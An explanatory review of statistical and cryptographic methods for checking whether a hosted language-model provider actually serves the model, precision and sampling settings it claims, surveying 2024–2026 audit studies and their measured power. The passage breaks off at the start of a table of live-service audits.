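# Checking that a hosted AI model runs the computation its provider claims

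## What a hosted-model claim says and who can check it

A hosted language model runs on computers that its users do not control. A user, or a program working for one, sends a prompt to an internet address called an endpoint. The company that runs the model, the provider, sends back text, a model name and a bill. Some providers trained the model themselves. Others serve open-weight models, which their developers have published for anyone to download, and resellers pass requests to another provider. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies of such services, describes the interface as the customer's only view of what the provider ran and charged for.

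A provider can therefore sell a cheaper product under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider might swap a large model for a smaller or compressed one to save memory and computing time, or reroute requests to a less busy variant when demand is high. The customer may never notice either change. A verifier is whoever checks the provider's claim, whether the customer, an auditor or a regulator. Most checks compare the provider's service with a reference deployment, which is a copy of the claimed model that the verifier runs or trusts.

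### One request, step by step

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The intermediate values are called activations. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

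A sampler then chooses. Under greedy decoding it takes the token with the highest logit. Otherwise chance plays a part, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain how most modern serving software brings it in. The sampler draws a random number g for each token from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, T, and adds the product to that token's logit ℓ. The token with the largest sum wins:

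chosen token = argmax over i of (ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ)

Filters may first remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p. A single starting number, the sampling seed, determines all the random numbers. Say two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed yields noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The sums are 2.1 and 2.4, so the sampler picks the second token, and anyone with the same logits and seed will get the same result. Matching the logits exactly is harder than matching the seed, because rounding differs slightly between machines.

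The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes logits for the next position. This token-by-token generation is called decode. Reading the prompt, called prefill, is faster because all the tokens already exist and the hardware can process them together. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, though the mathematics is the same. Verifiers use this speed in a procedure called replay, in which they feed the prompt and finished response through a reference deployment as one text and recover the logits and activations at every position in a single pass. Replay takes less machine time than generating the response did, but it still requires the weights and a machine big enough to hold them.

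Size is also why providers compress models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four bits. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. The label on a compressed model only roughly indicates how much it was compressed. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured builds of two open-weight models and found that labels overstated the compression by 11 to 40 per cent. One "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.2 bits per weight, because such builds keep some components at higher precision.

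### Three claims behind one model name

When a provider puts a model's name on a response, it makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The identity claim is that the provider loaded the right weights. The execution claim is that its machines carried out the model's operations correctly and at the stated precision. The generation claim is that it sampled the returned text from the model, using the customer's prompt and the agreed settings.

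A provider can use the model it claims to use without running it as claimed. Ferrara points out that matrix multiplications can run at different precision even when two model files match byte for byte. The precision depends partly on the GPU kernel, the small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. Comparing only the files would not reveal the difference.

Evidence that a model ran on a response does not show that the model generated it. A provider could write the response by some other means, run the claimed model over the finished text in prefill, and send the verifier the resulting activations, which would be correct. Karvonen and colleagues say that such evidence establishes "reconstructability", meaning that the model could have processed the text, but leaves open "generation authenticity", meaning that the model produced it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents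 a system of cryptographic proofs, similarly states that a proof about a standardised replay is no evidence that the provider's earlier run, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, took place.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, define identity as model family plus size, so a 4-bit copy of a model has the same identity as the original. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantized copy as a substitution. Karvonen and colleagues test a whole specification, which covers architecture, weights, precision, sampling settings and seed. *Seal, Then Sample* would also specify the revision of the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and the version of the serving software. The same service could therefore pass under the loosest of these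 definitions and fail under the others.

Zhou and colleagues write the promise as a contract with two conditions, which they call service integrity:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

For a prompt x, S(x) is the distribution of responses that the service produces, and M*(x) is the distribution that the contracted model would produce. D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε is the allowance for harmless numerical differences. The other condition is that the charge, c, equals the published price, π, of the tokens the service actually used, τ(x).

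Most of the difficulty is in choosing ε. An honest provider with a different type of GPU fails if ε is too low, and light quantization passes if it is too high. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-30B-A3B, where one supposedly honest software implementation differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately compressed deployment did. They conclude that the user has to decide which differences are acceptable. I can't think of a measurement that could settle this for the user.

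### Ways a deployment can depart from the claim

| Deviation | What happens at the provider | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or different model | An 8-billion-weight model, a fine-tuned variant or another family answers in place of the claimed one | Identity |
| Heavier quantization | Weights or intermediate results have fewer bits than stated | Identity if the stored weights differ, otherwise execution |
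| Changed system prompt | Undisclosed instructions precede the customer's text | Generation |
| Skipped computation | The software leaves out layers or other operations to save time | Execution |
| Wrong sampler | The temperature, filter or seed differs from the agreed one | Generation |
| Honest bug | Any of the above, by accident | Any |

A statistical test cannot tell the last row from the others, because the output does not show whether a change was intended. Bugs are still a serious part of the problem. Anthropic has disclosed a sampling fault that went undetected for weeks. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds overbilling to the list. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and an inflated count cannot be detected from the text.

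A provider need not deviate on every request. If it serves something else on a fraction f of them, the substitution share, the customer receives a mixture:

P(served) = (1 − f) · P(claimed) + f · P(other)

A provider that deviates on a smaller fraction f of requests is harder to detect but saves less money. Guo and colleagues rely on this trade-off when they assume that a cheating provider deviates on at least 10 per cent of requests. Cai and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the provider recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. An audit of such a provider is of little use unless its requests look like ordinary traffic.

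### What the verifier holds

A verifier who sees only text can run a behavioural audit, which is a statistical test on an endpoint's responses to ordinary requests. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens, which carry far more information than the text. When Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities, and the others returned at most the top 20 per position.

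Open weights let the verifier build a reference deployment and replay responses. Knowing the sampling seed makes this check stricter, because random sampling then gives the provider almost no freedom in what it outputs. Further checks depend on evidence that the provider sends: activation fingerprints (short summaries of the model's internal values), cryptographic proofs, or attestation (a processor's signed statement about the software loaded on it).

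Many of these schemes start from a commitment, a short published value that ties the provider to particular weights. A simple version is c = Hash(m‖r), where m is the weights, r is a random number, and the hash function scrambles them into a short string. A good commitment is binding, so the provider cannot later claim that other weights were the committed ones, and hiding, so the string reveals nothing about the weights. The commitment fixes which weights a later proof is about, but it is not itself evidence that any computation ran. To connect that proof to earlier test results, an evaluator also needs to know that those tests used the same weights.

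An ordinary customer can't run many of these checks on a model with closed weights. Comparing log probabilities, replaying the computation and checking an activation fingerprint all require a reference copy of the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that even under TOPLOC, a leading fingerprint scheme, the verifier must recompute the model's forward pass, which requires the weights and a good deal of GPU memory. The customer can still run a behavioural audit, but Zhou and colleagues observe that it can only compare a closed model with its own past outputs. Such an audit reveals drift but would miss a provider that has served the wrong model since the first day.

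A trusted auditor with privileged access could check the claim. Zhang and colleagues study an arrangement in which the auditor examines the claimed models once, in advance, and afterwards sees only what the service releases. The provider could also supply evidence, if it is willing. Zhou and colleagues' review includes ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms against a dishonest provider, none of which customers could adopt on their own.

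### Reading a test result

Most checks compare a score with a threshold. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, and the verifier raises a flag when the score would be surprising for an honest provider. The p-value is the probability that an honest provider would get a score at least as extreme as the one observed. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags, and power is the share of real deviations that it catches.

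Suppose a verifier scores four batches of responses from an honest deployment and gets 1, 2, 3 and 5, where a higher score means a greater distance from the reference. Four batches from a substituted model score 4, 6, 7 and 8. Flagging every batch that scores above 5 gives a false-positive rate of zero and a power of three in four. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all four substituted batches but also flags one of the four honest ones.

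AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random substituted batch scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the substituted batch scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.94. In the remaining pair, the substituted batch scores 4 and the honest one scores 5.

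A test with a high AUC can perform poorly at the thresholds an auditor would use. A weekly test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag an honest provider two or three times a year, which is why Karvonen and colleagues report AUC at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Passing a test is weak evidence of honesty if the test has low power, since a test with a power of 0.2 misses four cheating providers in five.

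Tests on text often use a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. The Hamming kernel, for instance, counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, so "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2 if each word is one token. Papers in this field use the word "kernel" alone for both string kernels and GPU kernels, which are unrelated.

### Why an evaluation needs a matching deployment

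Customers want what they paid for. Evaluators have a further reason to care, because an evaluation is valid only for the artefact it was run on, as Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026). A developer may test a model at full precision and release a build several times smaller, so Ferrara wants evaluation reports to name the precision and configuration they cover.

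Ferrara's *QuantiBias* experiments show that a compressed model can do well on refusal and multiple-choice bias tests but still produce stereotypes in open-ended answers. He tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight down to about 1.1. At every compressed level, the model refused about 98 per cent of directly harmful requests, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test stayed near 97 per cent. But when he gave the compressed builds open-ended requests in eight languages, an independent judge, a language model from another company, found a stereotype in roughly one answer in four.

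It is much less certain whether compression causes those stereotypes. The independent judge's rates were nearly flat from the 4-bit build to the 1-bit build, at 23.8, 26.7 and 26.6 per cent. With a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, the rate rose from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent, but Ferrara calls that rise provisional. On a separate benchmark, both judges' results showed an increase between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds. So the results are good evidence that short safety checks miss a problem in compressed models, but weaker evidence that compression makes the problem worse.

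Matching deployments matters for accuracy and safety as well as bias. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 95.2 to 87.7 per cent at the most extreme compression, one bit. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compared five quantization methods and found that performance on questions involving harmful instructions changed less in English than in other languages. An evaluator who rechecked a compressed build only in English could therefore miss the larger shifts.

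Proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention at a workshop held by FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety on 17 May 2026. FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), judges the task tractable with current methods and commercially useful, since it would let an auditor or user learn whether third-party results still apply to the model being served. The report also cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. FAR.AI has a stake in the field, and it acknowledges that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale. A signature that covered only the weights would also not show the numerical precision at which the model ran.

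Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request.

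## Statistical tests on the text an endpoint returns

A language model that samples its answers gives different ones to the same prompt, so a single response is weak evidence of which model wrote it, while a few hundred responses are much stronger evidence. The claimed model produces each possible answer with a certain probability, and compressing or replacing the model shifts those probabilities. A behavioural audit tests for that shift and does not require the provider's cooperation or knowledge.

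### Comparing two sets of completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the test that later work uses as a baseline. The verifier chooses some prompts and collects completions from the endpoint and from a reference deployment at the same settings. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test uses a string kernel to score how similar the completions are, because there are too many possible completions to compare how often each one appears. Llama 3, for example, picks every token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two long completions are rarely identical. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its completions should resemble the reference completions as closely as completions from the same set resemble one another.

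The distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two completions from the endpoint, y and y′ are two from the reference, k is the string kernel's score, and E is the average over many pairs. The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the last measures similarity between the two sets. The test pairs only completions of the same prompt.

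In a simple example, a prompt always gets a yes or a no. The endpoint returns yes 70 per cent of the time and the reference 50 per cent. The kernel k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, as do one endpoint answer and one reference answer. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

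Samples vary by chance, so the verifier also needs to know how large an MMD an honest endpoint would produce. The verifier can estimate this with a permutation test, which repeatedly mixes the two sets of answers, splits them again at random and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the MMD is at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the verifier has ten answers from each side, with seven yeses from the endpoint and five from the reference. About 65 per cent of shuffles give a gap at least that large, so the result is little evidence of a difference. With 100 answers from each side in the same proportions, the p-value drops to about 0.006.

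In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew both sets of completions from the reference 1,000 times and recorded how large the MMD became by chance. They used permutation only as an alternative. Drawing from the reference requires many more reference completions, but permutation can make the test somewhat less powerful.

The choice of string kernel matters more. A kernel that scores only exact matches can detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample may contain no exact matches. The Hamming kernel gives credit for partial matches by counting the positions at which two completions agree. However, the resulting MMD compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the Hamming MMD between them is zero even though they never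 give the same answer.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on deviations they created themselves. They took 25 random snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and had five Llama and Mistral models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They compared each full-precision model with copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and with a watermarked version whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 from each version, the median power was 77.4 per cent at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The Hamming kernel reached this power with fewer samples than the other kernels and the two classical tests they tried.

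Power varied widely around that median. Against 8-bit copies, it was 1.00 for both 70-billion-weight Llama models, 0.79 for Llama-3 8B, 0.30 for Mistral 7B and 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B. In another experiment, with Gemma-2 9B, it was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for flagging endpoints at random. A verifier therefore can't assume that a test that works on one model will work on another, even in the same family.

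The test detected larger changes more reliably. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test also detected every swap between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent. Those comparisons used characters rather than tokens, because different models split text into tokens differently. Using characters reduced the test's power to detect quantization.

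### One completion per prompt

Few customers send the same prompt ten times, so a provider watching for audits might notice one who does. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by repeating prompts only on the verifier's own machine. The verifier sends the endpoint 100 different prompts from real user conversations, once each, then runs each prompt 100 times on the reference deployment.

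The verifier scores each completion using the reference model's logits. At each position, it ranks all the tokens from most to least likely and records the rank of the chosen token. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. A completion whose three tokens ranked first, first and fourth scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.46. A high score means the completion contains tokens that were unlikely under the reference model. The endpoint doesn't have to return log probabilities.

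The verifier then works out where the endpoint's score falls among the reference's m scores for the same prompt:

r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of tied ones) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its completion comes from the same distribution as the reference completions, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With four reference scores, for example, the endpoint's score has a one in five chance of taking each place. Over many prompts, the values of r therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce too many values in some part of that range.

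A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how uneven the values are. The verifier sorts the n values from smallest to largest and compares each with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, ω² is about 0.02 if their values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.61 if they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The verifier rejects the provider's claim when ω² is above the level that an honest endpoint would exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

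Evenly distributed ranks would prove that the models match only if every possible completion had its own score, which is impractical. A substitute model would therefore pass the test if its completions had the same distribution of scores. Zhu and colleagues tested five scores and chose log-rank because it distinguished models best.

Their main measure of success is a different AUC from the one used for comparing scores. They let the provider swap in another model on a fraction f of requests, plotted the test's power for every f from 0 to 1, and took the area under that curve. A value of 1 would mean that the test catches even the smallest substitution share, and about 0.05 is what chance would give. They gave the rank test and the MMD test 100 endpoint completions each:

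| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test clearly outperformed the MMD test on one or two of the 4-bit models, but neither detected the 8-bit ones well. The MMD test also used less than half the 250 completions that Gao and colleagues used. On programming prompts, the MMD test did slightly better than the rank test on the 4-bit Gemma. The rank test was much stronger against a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with an area between 0.86 and 0.90.

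The method sends little traffic to the endpoint, but it requires 10,000 completions from a reference deployment, which the verifier needs the weights to run. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### Fingerprints from single words

Language models give far from random answers when asked for a random number. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put this and similar questions to 165 hosted models. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57. These patterns are stable enough to use as a fingerprint.

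The full set has ten questions in each of four languages. They ask for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and the result of a coin flip. Most models answered each combination of question and language, which Bruckner calls a cell, 30 times at a temperature of 1. Collecting all 326,047 responses cost about $34. The verifier needs only a trusted deployment of the model, not its weights or log probabilities. This deployment could be the developer's own endpoint, so a customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can also use the method.

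Bruckner measures the distance between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a), where a = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly the probabilities q describe answers that follow p. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. It is about 0.03 in the earlier yes-or-no example. The median distance, averaged over all the cells, was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

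A verifier accepts the provider's claim if the average distance falls below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. With a single cell, it was 23.3 per cent. At 15 answers per cell, it fell to 10.6 per cent with eight cells (120 queries) and 9.5 per cent with 16 cells (240 queries). All 40 cells gave 7.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the first eight.

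An error rate of 7.3 per cent is good for a screening test but too high to justify accusing a provider. Suppose ten endpoints out of 100 serve a different model from the one claimed. The test would catch about nine of them, but it would also flag six or seven of the other 90, so about four flags in ten would be false.

The experiment is also easier than many real audits. All of Bruckner's impostors were other models, and Bruckner ran no controlled test with a quantized copy of the right one. In the genuine trials, both halves of the answers came from the same mix of providers over the same period. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC (in the ordinary sense) fell from 0.971 to 0.880, though part of that fall may be due to providers that did serve something different. Bruckner also excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because their final word isn't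 a direct sample.

Bruckner sorts dishonest providers into three tiers. An oblivious provider substitutes models without looking at the requests. A filtering provider recognises published audit questions and answers them with the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to reproduce the claimed model's answers to everyday questions. Bruckner claims full protection against the oblivious provider, and argues that a filtering provider would struggle because verifiers can keep rewording the questions. An emulating provider would have to imitate the claimed model so well that it would come close to running it.

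The arguments about the filtering and emulating tiers are untested. Bruckner leaves an experiment with reworded questions to future work, so nobody yet knows how well a fingerprint works when the questions are reworded, as the defence requires. There is also evidence against relying on a fixed set of questions. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites GhostPrint, a demonstration from the same year in which a model trained to mimic the real model's answers to a limited set of fingerprint questions could pass for it.

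### Ventor-QTest

Many open-weight models are too big for a verifier to run. The smallest recommended deployment of Kimi K2 at its full context length, for example, takes 16 data-centre GPUs. Ventor-QTest, a method from Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, therefore uses a trusted endpoint as its reference, usually one run by the model's developer. The trusted endpoint has to return log probabilities, but the endpoint under test only has to return text.

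The first part of the method measures the average difference between the endpoint and the reference. The verifier prepares 12 prompts, each asking for a choice among a few digits, and requests the probabilities of those digits from the reference once. It then sends each prompt to the endpoint 50 times, for a total of 600 one-token requests, and counts how often each digit comes back. It groups all other responses as "other", along with any digit that the reference would produce less than once in 50 tries.

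The verifier compares the counts with the reference probabilities using the KL divergence. If the endpoint returns yes 70 per cent of the time and the reference 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Random variation makes the estimate positive even for an honest endpoint, so Wu and colleagues simulate 20,000 honest sets of counts for each prompt and subtract their average divergence. They call the corrected figure, averaged over the 12 prompts, the average fidelity loss. An honest endpoint should score about zero, sometimes slightly below.

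They also calculated how many requests a verifier needs for 90 per cent power. With the overall false-positive rate held to 5 per cent across six endpoints, the numbers are:

| Smallest average KL divergence to detect | Requests per endpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 360 |
| 0.03 | 624 |
| 0.02 | 948 |
| 0.01 | 1,908 |

Halving the difference roughly doubles the number of requests needed. Even so, 600 requests cost about a third of a US cent at the list price of the tested model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures come from an approximation, and they don't show how large a divergence an 8-bit copy would cause.

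An average can miss an endpoint that is usually faithful and occasionally far off, as might happen if one machine in a pool runs a different build. The second part of Ventor-QTest looks for this. The endpoint writes 20 separate sequences of 500 tokens, and the reference supplies its probabilities at every position. For each token the verifier calculates a centred surprise:

e = −log p(token) − H(p)

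The entropy, H(p), is the average surprise of tokens sampled from the reference, and a token's centred surprise is its surprise minus H(p). Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The likely token has a centred surprise of −0.22 and the unlikely one +1.98, so their probability-weighted average is zero. Over a long sequence, an endpoint that runs the claimed model should therefore average close to zero. Wu and colleagues record the size of this average for every sequence and report the worst results as "extreme fidelity loss".

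This part requires much more computation from the reference, which has to rescore 10,000 positions per endpoint. It has no pass mark, and 20 sequences are too few to estimate how often rare failures happen. A substitute model could also score well by accident, because a change in the randomness of its answers can cancel out other differences.

Wu and colleagues compared their average score with log probabilities supplied by three endpoints and found a correlation of 0.97. With only three endpoints, the smallest p-value their test could have given was 0.167. The method also assumes that repeated requests are independent. Caching or routing on the provider's side could break that assumption, which would make the method's p-values too small.

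They consider five kinds of provider behaviour:

- honest differences in software or settings
- undisclosed quantization
- occasional drops in fidelity
- substitution of another model
- selective routing, where the provider sends suspected audits to the genuine model

Ventor-QTest can detect the effects of the first four but can't tell them apart. Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that it detects selective routing. They argue that any fixed set of questions fails once a provider can recognise it, and that keeping the questions secret only delays this. Adding a fresh random string to a prompt prevents the provider from preparing an answer in advance, but it doesn't make the prompt look like ordinary traffic.

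### Log probabilities and drift

When an endpoint returns log probabilities, the verifier needs far fewer requests. Estimating a probability of 0.7 from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take 2,100 answers, whereas the verifier can get that probability from the log probability returned by a single request.

Log Probability Tracking, a method by Chauvin and others, cheaply monitors an endpoint for changes over time using the log probabilities returned with one output token. Suppose a verifier sends the same short prompt every day, and the first token has a log probability of about −0.36, or a probability of 0.70. If the log probability drops to −0.51 and stays there, the probability has fallen to 0.60 and something at the provider has changed. A related method, B3IT, looks for changes using output tokens alone.

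Tracking an endpoint over time can't reveal a substitution that was there from the start. The provider also controls the log probabilities it returns, so Wu and colleagues exclude those from the tested endpoint from their main score.

A verifier with the weights can compare the endpoint's log probabilities with its own, but ordinary numerical variation means that the same model can give different values on different setups. Cai and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting with two kinds of GPU and several versions of two popular software packages, vLLM and Transformers. The log probabilities differed between setups even within the first 20 tokens. A busy provider adds further variation because its machines process many customers' requests in batches. The verifier therefore has to learn how much an honest deployment varies before it can set a threshold. Cai and colleagues still considered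 log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but not accurate enough to be conclusive.

Exact text comparison fared worse. On 100 prompts, the outputs of hosted copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never exactly matched those of a local copy, even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

### Where text tests lost power

Cai and colleagues also examined methods a customer could apply to text alone. One was a classifier, a model trained to recognise which of two language models wrote a passage. They trained it on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. Earlier work had reported about 98 per cent accuracy in telling different models apart, and around 80 per cent for larger and smaller models in the same series. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 48.7 and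 51.7 per cent, no better than chance.

Asking a model to identify itself worked no better. The models often gave their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5 per cent of questions about size or precision got a reliable answer, and a hidden system prompt could change even the name they gave.

Compression barely changed scores on standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent at full precision and 77.8 per cent at 8 bits. The 8-bit copy scored higher than the original on a set of difficult science questions. A provider could also attribute a low score to a high temperature if it didn't disclose the setting.

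The MMD test had more success, but only with large models. Cai and colleagues found that its power against 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. This fits Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, but not the power of 0.79 they found for Llama-3 8B. With the 70-billion-weight Llama models, the test worked when the compressed copy answered every request. When the copy answered only 20 per cent of requests, the power fell to about 0.05, which is no better than chance.

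Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider, and they recommended trusted hardware instead.

### What the 2026 methods answer

The newer methods can be set beside the older ones by what they ask of the endpoint and the reference:

| Method | Requests to the endpoint | Needed from the reference | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | About 250 per test | About 250 completions, more to simulate the null | Median power of 77.4 per cent |
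| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 10,000 completions with logits | Power area of 0.39 to 0.64 at 4 bits, 0.05 to 0.13 at 8 bits |
| Single-token fingerprint | 120 to 600 short answers | A similar number of short answers | Equal error rate of 10.6 to 7.3 per cent |
| Ventor-QTest, average part | 600 single tokens | 12 requests with log probabilities | 90 per cent planned power at a KL divergence of about 0.03 |
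| Ventor-QTest, sequence part | 20 long sequences | 10,000 requests with log probabilities | No pass mark |

Cai and colleagues found the best evidence in log probabilities, which many providers withhold. Bruckner's fingerprints and Ventor-QTest avoid this problem because they need only text from the endpoint under test, and they cost little enough that a customer can repeat the audit every day.

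Tests on sampled text are evidently less sensitive to a change of GPU than exact comparisons are, which partly answers the objection about numerical variation. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of GPU, their rank test flagged the difference in 6 to 9 per cent of trials, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance. The MMD test flagged it in 8 to 14 per cent. The effect of a change of serving software is harder to judge. In Wu and colleagues' trial, the developer's own endpoint passed with a score of −0.0007, but that compared a service with itself. All six outside providers failed. They may all have departed from the claimed model in some way that customers would care about, or the test may react to legitimate differences in software. The trial didn't include an independent deployment known to be faithful, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

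Text tests still often miss 8-bit copies of small models, and the best controlled evidence for this comes from Gao, Zhu and Cai and their colleagues. Neither Bruckner nor Wu and colleagues compared a model with a compressed copy of itself while keeping everything else the same. One of the six failing endpoints declared 8-bit precision, but it also ran on its own provider's software, so precision may not have caused the failure.

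There has been less progress on providers that mix models. Bruckner didn't test mixtures. The sequence part of Ventor-QTest might reveal occasional lapses, but it has no threshold for deciding whether a lapse is real. Wu and colleagues point to IRIS, another method from 2026, which audits partial substitution from text alone. More requests would help any of these tests, but the number needed rises as the substitution share falls.

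No text test solves the problem of providers that recognise an audit. The rank-based test comes closest, because it uses ordinary prompts and never repeats one. The 2026 methods repeat short, unusual questions many times, which makes them cheap to run but easier to spot. They are better suited to catching careless providers and honest mistakes than providers trying to avoid detection.

### What a rejection shows

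A rejection is evidence that the endpoint's answers follow a different distribution from the reference's. The result applies only to the prompts, settings and period that the verifier tested. Wu and colleagues state that text alone can't show which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose.

Sometimes a test flags an endpoint for a trivial reason. When Zhu and colleagues tested a copy of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in only 21 per cent of trials.

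The verifier's reference can also be wrong. Software puts a customer's prompt into a template before the model reads it, and the default template for Llama 3.1 included the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the providers' token counts matched the older Llama 3 template instead, so they used that one in their reference. Otherwise, they would have compared responses to different prompts.

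A rejection also doesn't mean the service is worse. Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of programming problems. Two deployments can give very different wrong answers and get the same score. In Wu and colleagues' trial, scores on difficult science questions ranged from 69.7 to 74.7 per cent, with overlapping margins of error, even though six of the seven endpoints had failed the average test.

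When an endpoint fails a test, a verifier can narrow down the cause by changing the reference model. If the endpoint fails against the full-precision model but passes against a 4-bit copy, quantization is a plausible explanation. Gao and colleagues similarly used two references when auditing live services, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. A verifier can also use fingerprints to guess which model might have replaced the claimed one, but these guesses are not very reliable. The nearest match in Bruckner's collection belonged to the right family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance.

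These tests can't show whether a provider intended to deceive its users. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as innocent reasons for a mismatch, and publishes the raw responses so that a provider can contest the result. Someone would need the provider's logs or configuration to investigate intent.

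## What audits of live services have found

Researchers have audited commercial endpoints since 2024, and each audit below found some endpoints that did not match its reference. Most of these audits covered open-weight models. Moonshot AI, for example, checked the companies that host its model Kimi K2. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers do not sell them.

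| Audit | Date | Tested | Reference | Test | Result |
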